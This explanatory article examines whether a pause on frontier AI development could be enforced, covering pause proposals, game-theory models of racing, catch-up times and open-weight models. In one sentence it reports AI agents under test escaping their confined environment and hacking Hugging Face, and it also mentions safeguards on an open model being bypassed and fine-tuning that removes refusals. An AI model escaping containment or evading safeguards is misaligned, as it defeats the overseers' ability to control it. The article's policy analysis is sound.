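# Could a pause on frontier AI development be enforced? Rivals, open-weight models and shareholders

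## What a pause would mean and who has called for one

A pause on frontier AI development would mean not training AI models more capable than those that already exist, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Campaigners first made the demand prominent in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies supported a milder measure they call pacing, which means slowing the rate at which models gain capability without stopping training. The usual objection is that nobody could enforce either one, because a company that stopped would hand its lead to a competitor and no one can make everybody stop at once. Whether that objection is right depends a good deal on exactly what has to stop and who does the stopping.

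### What would stop and what would carry on

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers build one in two broad stages and then put it to use.

In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next piece of data in a huge collection of text, code and images. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, set it tasks such as fixing a fault in a program, score its attempts, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The parameters then mostly stay fixed while customers use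 the model. Developers also use their own models, and increasingly have them write the code and run the experiments for the next model.

A pause would stop developers from pretraining more capable models but let people keep using the ones they have. Later training is harder to classify. The 2023 proposal would have let developers go on refining existing systems, Fortune (2023) reported, and that exemption looks much larger now. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who attributes most of the recent jump in mathematical and hacking ability to more later training, done in older data centres. If he is right, a ban on pretraining alone would leave a main source of progress running, and a serious pause would also have to restrict work that looks from outside much like routine product improvement.

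A common way to decide which models a pause would cover is to set a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which the rule applies. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a proxy for it.

Pauses also differ by who decides on them. In a voluntary pause, a company stops on its own. In a coordinated pause, several companies or states agree to stop together, and in a mandated pause, the law requires them to stop. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks was a small voluntary pause.

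### What enforcement requires

Enforcing a pause means detecting a breach, identifying who committed it, and imposing a consequence that outweighs what the violator gained. Enforcing a speed limit with cameras similarly requires recording a car's speed, tracing its number plate to a driver, and setting a fine that outweighs the benefit of arriving sooner. The first two tasks make up most of what specialists call verification, which is checking that the parties to a pause are keeping it.

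Heavy penalties can make up for weak detection. Suppose a developer expects to gain G from a forbidden training run, faces a chance p that someone will both notice the run and trace it, and would then suffer a loss C. The developer has no incentive to cheat when p × C is greater than G. If half of all breaches are detected and traced, the loss must be more than twice the gain. If only one in ten is, the loss must be more than ten times the gain. This reasoning fails when the developer expects the gain to be decisive, such as a permanent lead over every rival, because no later penalty could match it. Others would then have to detect the run early enough to stop it.

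### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading lab announced a pause in response. The letter said little about enforcement and, as Fortune noted, did not explain how verification would work.

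Researchers soon suggested a narrower trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause depending on the results. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and experts who agree that labs should pause may still disagree about who should enforce it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned with a broader demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

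In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped their confined environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next. Signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research.

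The statement asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not call for a slowdown yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready if slowing down ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) estimates, using rough headcounts from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Musk's xAI seems to have signed.

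The signatories reason that labs face a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses in the headline of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, disagrees, arguing that the danger is now great enough to make stopping alone rational and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for the next to follow. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause outright. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow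 the AI race* (2026).

### Amodei's three steps

The most developed proposal from a company head followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he thought, would repay the study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

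1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
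3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Wheatley's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reprints a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk replied, "Dario is right," according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Both responses were favourable, but Altman firmly committed only to the first step, and Musk made no commitment.

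Evaluators inside a company are well placed to detect a breach, and it is clear who is responsible, but detection alone brings no penalty. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are there because government requires them and can levy severe fines. Without that backing, he expects evaluators to fail as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron. Amodei did ask for a legal requirement, which answers part of the criticism, but it still applies to any company whose evaluators are there only by invitation.

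Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the legislation he outlines would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. For a company that fell short, a block on training would in effect be a mandated pause, so pacing of this kind would need the same enforcement as a pause.

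The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Dario Amodei should go further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

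### The developers

Any pause would have to bind the companies below, or at least take them into account. A listed company is one whose shares the public can trade on a stock exchange.

| Developer | Models | Stock-market status |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Gemini | Listed |
| Microsoft | MAI | Listed |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | Listed |
| Amazon | Nova | Listed |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Grok | Listed |
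| Anthropic | Claude | Listed since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT | Preparing for a possible listing in September 2026 |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Qwen, Hunyuan, Ernie | Listed |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | GLM, MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | Kimi, DeepSeek | Unlisted at the start of 2026 |

Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to ABC News. The company, whose chief executive argues for slowing down, now answers to public shareholders.

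### The objection in four premises

thezvi sorts the objections to a pause into three: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, and AI is not powerful enough to need a pause. Only the first is about enforcement. Someone could think a pause desirable and still believe it impossible, for these reasons:

1. **Rivals would fill the gap.** If one company or country stopped, others would soon reach the capability at which it stopped and then pass it.
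2. **No one could stop open-weight developers.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its makers cannot recall it, and outsiders can go on training it.
3. **No one could detect breaches.** A forbidden training run could hide among the lawful work of a data centre, or in a secret one.
4. **Shareholders would not allow listed companies to comply.** They would sell their shares, sue, or replace the directors.

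Critics raised the problems of rivals and open-weight models as soon as the July statement appeared. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects the responses, including the question of why China would wait if American labs paced themselves and a prediction that work on the next version of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, would not slow down. Other critics instead told the signatories that they could simply stop work themselves.

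The premises threaten some kinds of pause more than others. The first is most damaging to a company that stops alone, and it matters less to a coordinated pause the more rivals join. The third hardly matters to a company that pauses openly and by its own choice, but it could ruin an agreement between states that distrust each other. The fourth assumes that directors have a choice, and a legal mandate would take most of that choice away. The first also assumes that rivals are close behind the leader because they are nearly as good. If they are close because they learn from what the leader publishes and sells, they would slow down too once the leader stopped.

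## How quickly rivals would fill the gap

The claim that rivals would fill the gap runs in four steps:

1. More capable AI brings commercial and military power, so being ahead is worth a great deal.
2. A developer that stops stands still while its rivals carry on.
3. The rivals reach the level at which it stopped, and then pass it.
4. From then on the most capable models, with whatever dangers they carry, belong to developers that chose not to stop. The pause has given away the lead and made nobody safer.

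If the second step holds, the third will eventually follow. How long that would take and whether rivals would carry on as before are separate questions.

### Who expects the gap to close

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chance of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, with democracies holding China back through security and export controls, and China limiting its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. In his September essay, he argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

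Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, names two ways to win the AI race: own the open-weight model everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's slowdown plan threatens both, and that China already leads in open-weight models.

*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a post in which the technology analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta, software companies and other model developers can use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing. Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

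All three assume that a lead, once lost, is hard to win back, which is plausible but not guaranteed. RAND researchers have built an economic model of when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. It tracks the gaps between two economies in technology quality, intensity of deployment and hardware, since a gap in one can widen the others.

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) disputes the second step. It argues that if American companies slowed, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on the outputs. China would then slow down too, even without an agreement. How much it would slow depends on how heavily its companies rely on American models and algorithms.

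Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that anyone was slowing. He told Roytburg that the labs had announced no moratorium on training, and that either everybody would race or everybody would agree to slow. That situation needs a different kind of enforcement from the prisoner's dilemma that the employees' statement brought to mind.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

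In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) imagines two countries choosing whether to pause or continue AI development. Each values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at a further 4. They share that control equally if both pause or both continue, but if only one continues, it gets all of it. Continuing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 40% if both do.

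If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that continues alone can expect 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The same arithmetic fills in the rest of the table, in which A's payoff comes first:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A continues** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by continuing and 2.5 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1.0 by continuing and 0.6 by pausing. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do. B does the same, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

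Now suppose that a country racing alone is more dangerous than Gan assumed, with a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, and leave every other number as it was:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| **A continues** | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. If A is sure that B will pause, it now prefers to pause too, because it gets 2.5 by pausing and 2.2 by continuing. If it expects B to continue, it continues. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks the probability that B will pause is more than two-thirds.

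In the prisoner's dilemma, A still gains 0.7 by continuing, even with proof that B has paused. Someone has to threaten A with a loss greater than 0.7, or greater than 1.4 if half of all breaches go unnoticed. In the stag hunt, A only needs good evidence that B has stopped, which inspectors could supply without the power to punish anyone.

The game that real developers are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think the race is. With Gan's other numbers fixed, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once a lone racer's chance of causing a catastrophe passes 34%. If that chance is 40% and the chance of catastrophe when both sides race is above 60%, pausing is best whatever the other side does, which is roughly Geoffrey Irving's position.

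Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these lines. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that surveys of AI researchers have medians of only 5 to 10%. These figures measure slightly different things, but someone is probably in a prisoner's dilemma if they believe the surveys and probably not if they believe the AI Futures Project.

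Leaders' statements are weaker evidence. Amodei would back a complete pause under a verifiable global agreement that included China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026). A player in a stag hunt would want that, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, since it gains if the other side believes it and stops. Leavy quotes with approval President Trump's view that whoever wins AI, wins. Anyone who puts that much weight on control will see a prisoner's dilemma unless the risk is very high. Actions that put a company's position at risk would tell us more, but Anthropic's have been too small to risk much. Besides delaying one pretraining run by at least six weeks, it will wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors, as The Express Tribune reports.

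Developers may also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose developer A sees a stag hunt and developer B sees a prisoner's dilemma. B will continue, and A, expecting this, will continue too. One important developer with a low estimate of the risk is enough to make assurance insufficient. Penalties would then have to apply to that developer, though perhaps not to the others.

It might help if a developer that is behind pauses first, a case that the LessWrong post *pause from behind losing heroically* considers. A leader that no longer fears being overtaken may give up some months of progress to reduce a high risk of AI takeover to a low one. When there are many developers, all of those behind the leader have to pause, which is much harder to arrange.

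### The number of racers and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which no team can stop and each chooses only how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

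Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. A team bears the extra risk of taking fewer precautions only if it wins, so that risk deters it less when its chances are lower. The race is also more dangerous when every team knows where the others stand, because the leader can then be exactly as careful as its lead allows. It takes full precautions if it is far ahead and hardly any if the second team is close behind.

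Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams reduce the danger because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. When enmity is low and corner-cutting gives a large advantage, it can also be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

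In Gan's model of competing companies, labs also race harder when they have more rivals. They put 11% of their compute into making models more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and the 95% maximum when there are four or five. Gan assumed the 50% figure and fitted the model to it, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The result about knowledge complicates verification. Developers in a stag hunt need to know that their rivals have stopped, but an inspector who also reveals how close those rivals are in capability could make a later race more reckless. It would be safer to report only whether a company is complying, without disclosing how capable its models are.

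### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the capability of a leader that has stopped. The obvious guess is that a follower six months behind needs six months. Gan shows why it might need longer, using an equation for the follower's speed:

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

Here F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. Gan measures both on an index where 0 is an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The left side is how much the follower's capability rises each month.

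The first term on the right is the follower's own research. The number a sets its initial speed, and the factor e^(γt) increases that speed as the follower installs more chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so this factor doubles once a year. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents the help AI models give to AI research, and it grows tenfold as the index rises from 0 to 1.

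The second term is diffusion, the progress a follower makes by learning from the leader's ideas, outputs and published work. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, and δ is 10.6% in Gan's scenario. The "max" sets diffusion to zero once the follower catches up, since it then has nothing left to learn from the leader. At the start, diffusion adds about 0.0062 a month to the follower's index and the follower's own research adds about 0.0014, so diffusion supplies 81% of its progress.

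A simplified example with rounder numbers shows what happens when the leader halts. Suppose a follower is 30 points behind and initially gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower catches up. When the gap is 15 points, diffusion supplies only 2 points a month, and near the end it supplies almost none. The follower closes the first half of the gap in about four months and the second half in about eight more. The total is 12 months, as in Gan's scenario, compared with six months if the follower had kept its initial speed.

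A follower that does more of its own research loses less speed on the way. Gan kept the lag at six months and varied how the follower makes its progress:

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

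The last row describes a follower with as much compute as the leader. It needs less than six months because it has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. Six months earlier, the leader had half of today's compute.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example, not from measurements, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. His model therefore gives no independent evidence that a halted leader would have a year before rivals caught up. In the model, a follower six months behind would take that long only if it got most of its progress from the leader. The share from diffusion also depends heavily on the lag. If catching up takes 12 months, a simpler version of the model puts the share at 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

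If a leader did have a year, it might be able to use the time to make a catastrophe less likely. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries race and 29% when the leader pauses alone for 12 months and works on safety. If both pause, the chance is only slightly lower, at 27%. But these figures assume that all danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the index. If the danger continues until the follower gets there too, the leader's lone pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. Even with a comfortable lead, the case for pausing alone depends heavily on what the leader could do about the follower afterwards.

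Governments could also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security against theft and copying, extends it from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, extends it to 13.5. A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. In the scenario, the follower never overtakes a leader that keeps just 0.86% of its compute on capability research, but the lead shrinks until the leader has almost no time to react to anything the follower does.

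### What a single company's stop would buy

A company that stops by itself is in a much worse position than the leading country in this scenario. Its nearest rivals are other leading companies, which may be only weeks or months behind and have comparable compute. Gan's formula without diffusion gives such rivals a catch-up time slightly shorter than their lag, about 0.9 months for a rival one month behind and 2.6 months for one three months behind. If a rival could copy any of the paused company's work, it would catch up sooner.

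Once the second company has passed the first, a longer stop adds no further delay, because the frontier then moves at the second company's pace. If the second company was one month behind, each new capability arrives roughly a month later than it would have done, whether the first company stops for two months or two years. The first company loses its whole lead if it stops for longer than the second takes to catch up, and only part of it if it restarts sooner.

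Rivals might change their own pace in response to a stop. Gan modelled three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When one of them almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of compute they devote to it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would bring it down to 6%, so the lone company achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. This result counts against the claim that stopping alone achieves nothing, but the model's inputs are again assumptions.

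The same model suggests why a voluntary promise by all three would not last. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company racing for the prize accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, 0.0025 would be enough, mainly because no company would lose its place by delaying. Once all three had slowed as much as the rule would require, each would gain by speeding up, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing company's threshold falls to 0.017, still about seven times as high as under the rule.

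The objection that rivals would fill the gap is therefore strong against a pause by a single company and weaker against a pause by a group. A pause delays frontier development only until the nearest capable developer outside it catches up. When one American company stops, that developer is another American company, and the delay is weeks or a few months. If all the leading American companies stopped together, the nearest developer would probably be Chinese, and the delay could approach a year if that company depends on American work as heavily as Gan's scenario assumes.

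## What open-weight developers could do without the leaders

Most of the Chinese companies close behind the American leaders publish the weights, or trained parameters, of their models. These companies have little in common with the volunteers who modify the released models, but the objection that no one could stop open-weight developers treats both as one group.

Open-weight developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu in China and Amazon in the United States. They need data centres, investors and customers, and each answers to a government. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other firms run the model on their own chips. Because such a company is easy to find and depends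 on a steady supply of hardware, a government that wanted it to stop would know where to apply pressure.

A pause would be much harder to enforce on volunteers, who include hobbyists, academics and small firms in many countries. Most of them build on other people's models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that came with a full account of its training data. Volunteers therefore get a finished model without the means to recreate it. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. No pause could bind all these people, so the important question is how far they could get by themselves.

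### Running and modifying released models

Nobody can recall released weights. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the size of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that even a developer that never released its model could not prove it had deleted every copy, because training spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way.

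Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. The biggest open models need somewhat more than a few. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At four bits each, they occupy 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A university could manage that, but someone at home would have to wait for a smaller model to catch up. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

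A pause could prevent more dangerous successors to today's open-weight models, but the models already released would stay in circulation. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Within about five months, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

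Barnett would let people keep running existing models during a pause because he does not think any of them are catastrophically dangerous. If someone released the weights of a model that was, governments would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it, which he thinks might be impossible. Starting a pause after such a release would therefore be much worse than starting before it, no matter how well governments controlled training afterward.

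Owners of the weights can also train them further. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro this way, by giving K3 more training instead of pretraining a new model. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. A ban that covered only pretraining would not have prevented that improvement.

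Most volunteers still can't do further training on this scale. Adjusting every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software has to store the parameter, its proposed correction and running averages of past corrections. A model with 3 trillion parameters therefore needs 48 terabytes, or 600 of the same chips. Volunteers usually freeze the original parameters and train a small set of extra ones. This takes much less memory and can remove a model's refusals or teach it a specialist subject, but it is less likely to make the model much more capable in general.

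Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, can improve a model further. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, and separate machines can do that and send back the text. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on scattered machines.

Reinforcement learning depends on the model succeeding some of the time. Trainers need about ten attempts to get a success to reinforce if the model solves a task once in ten tries, but about a million if it solves the task once in a million. The method therefore works best on tasks the model can already nearly do. Companies with many users have a further advantage because they may be able to train directly on those users' feedback, according to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter on open models.

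### Learning from models that have stopped improving

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It saves compute because the student copies good answers instead of discovering them. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the 3% figure may not hold for frontier models.

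A developer can train its model on answers bought from a stronger model, without access to that model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange ran to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the total would be 16 billion tokens. Training a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token on that much text takes about 5 × 10²¹ operations, one twenty-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation training run, so a limit on training compute would not catch it.

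If the leading companies paused development but kept selling their existing models, followers could keep distilling them. But those models would no longer improve, and a follower would need its own data and reinforcement learning to surpass them. Followers would also have no access to any stronger models the leaders had trained but not released.

Volunteers can distil the best open-weight models without anyone's permission, and no company can close their accounts. They also get more information from each answer, because running the teacher model themselves lets them see the probability it gave to every possible next token, not just the one it chose. That helps them make smaller and cheaper copies, but it doesn't give them a better teacher than the best model already released.

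### Training a new model from scratch

Companies and volunteers differ most in their ability to pretrain models. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that over a long run. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29,000 chips 100 days. A large company or a state can assemble such a cluster, but volunteers cannot.

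Volunteers can pool smaller clusters over the internet, but exchanging data between them is slow. In a data centre, chips exchange their proposed corrections to the model after every training step. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours on a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Newer methods reduce this communication by letting each site train alone for many steps and then share a compressed summary of its changes.

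Prime Intellect used such a method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10²² operations. In early 2026 participants in Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for computing, trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only about 1/210 of the yardstick.

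These methods work most easily when every site has enough memory for a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Barnett suggests that regulators could therefore limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. He also points out that frontier companies publish research on distributed training, so a pause that covered this research would deprive volunteers of some help.

### What the measured lag can predict

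Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index of many tests, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Epoch AI does much the same with its own index and averages the result over time. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

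Other studies have looked only at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on individual security problems and simulated attacks on company networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of cyber capability.

| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
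|---|---|---|
| General capability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General capability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, 2026 (Mozilla) | Best available | 4.4 months |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | Best available | 4–6 months |
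| Tests with secret questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | Best available | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on secret questions suggests that some open-weight developers have tuned their models to the public tests, so the shortest figures probably understate their lag. Raschka's figures also depend on the day he takes them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later, the same model was 93 days behind, simply because time had passed. Closed labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

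Followers could take longer than these lags to catch up because, as in Gan's model, they may slow down once the leaders stop and leave them less to copy. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 index points with a four-month lag, so the leaders were gaining about 2 points a month. Followers would close that gap in four months if they gained 2 points a month after a halt, but would need eight months if they gained only 1.

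Simple projections from Mozilla's figures can be badly wrong. Mozilla reports that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that the closed leader handles tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up about three months after the leaders stopped, or overtake them in about 11 months if nobody stopped. But Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so there is no sign that open models are about to overtake closed ones. Open developers who learn from the leaders can keep pace with them without being able to pass them.

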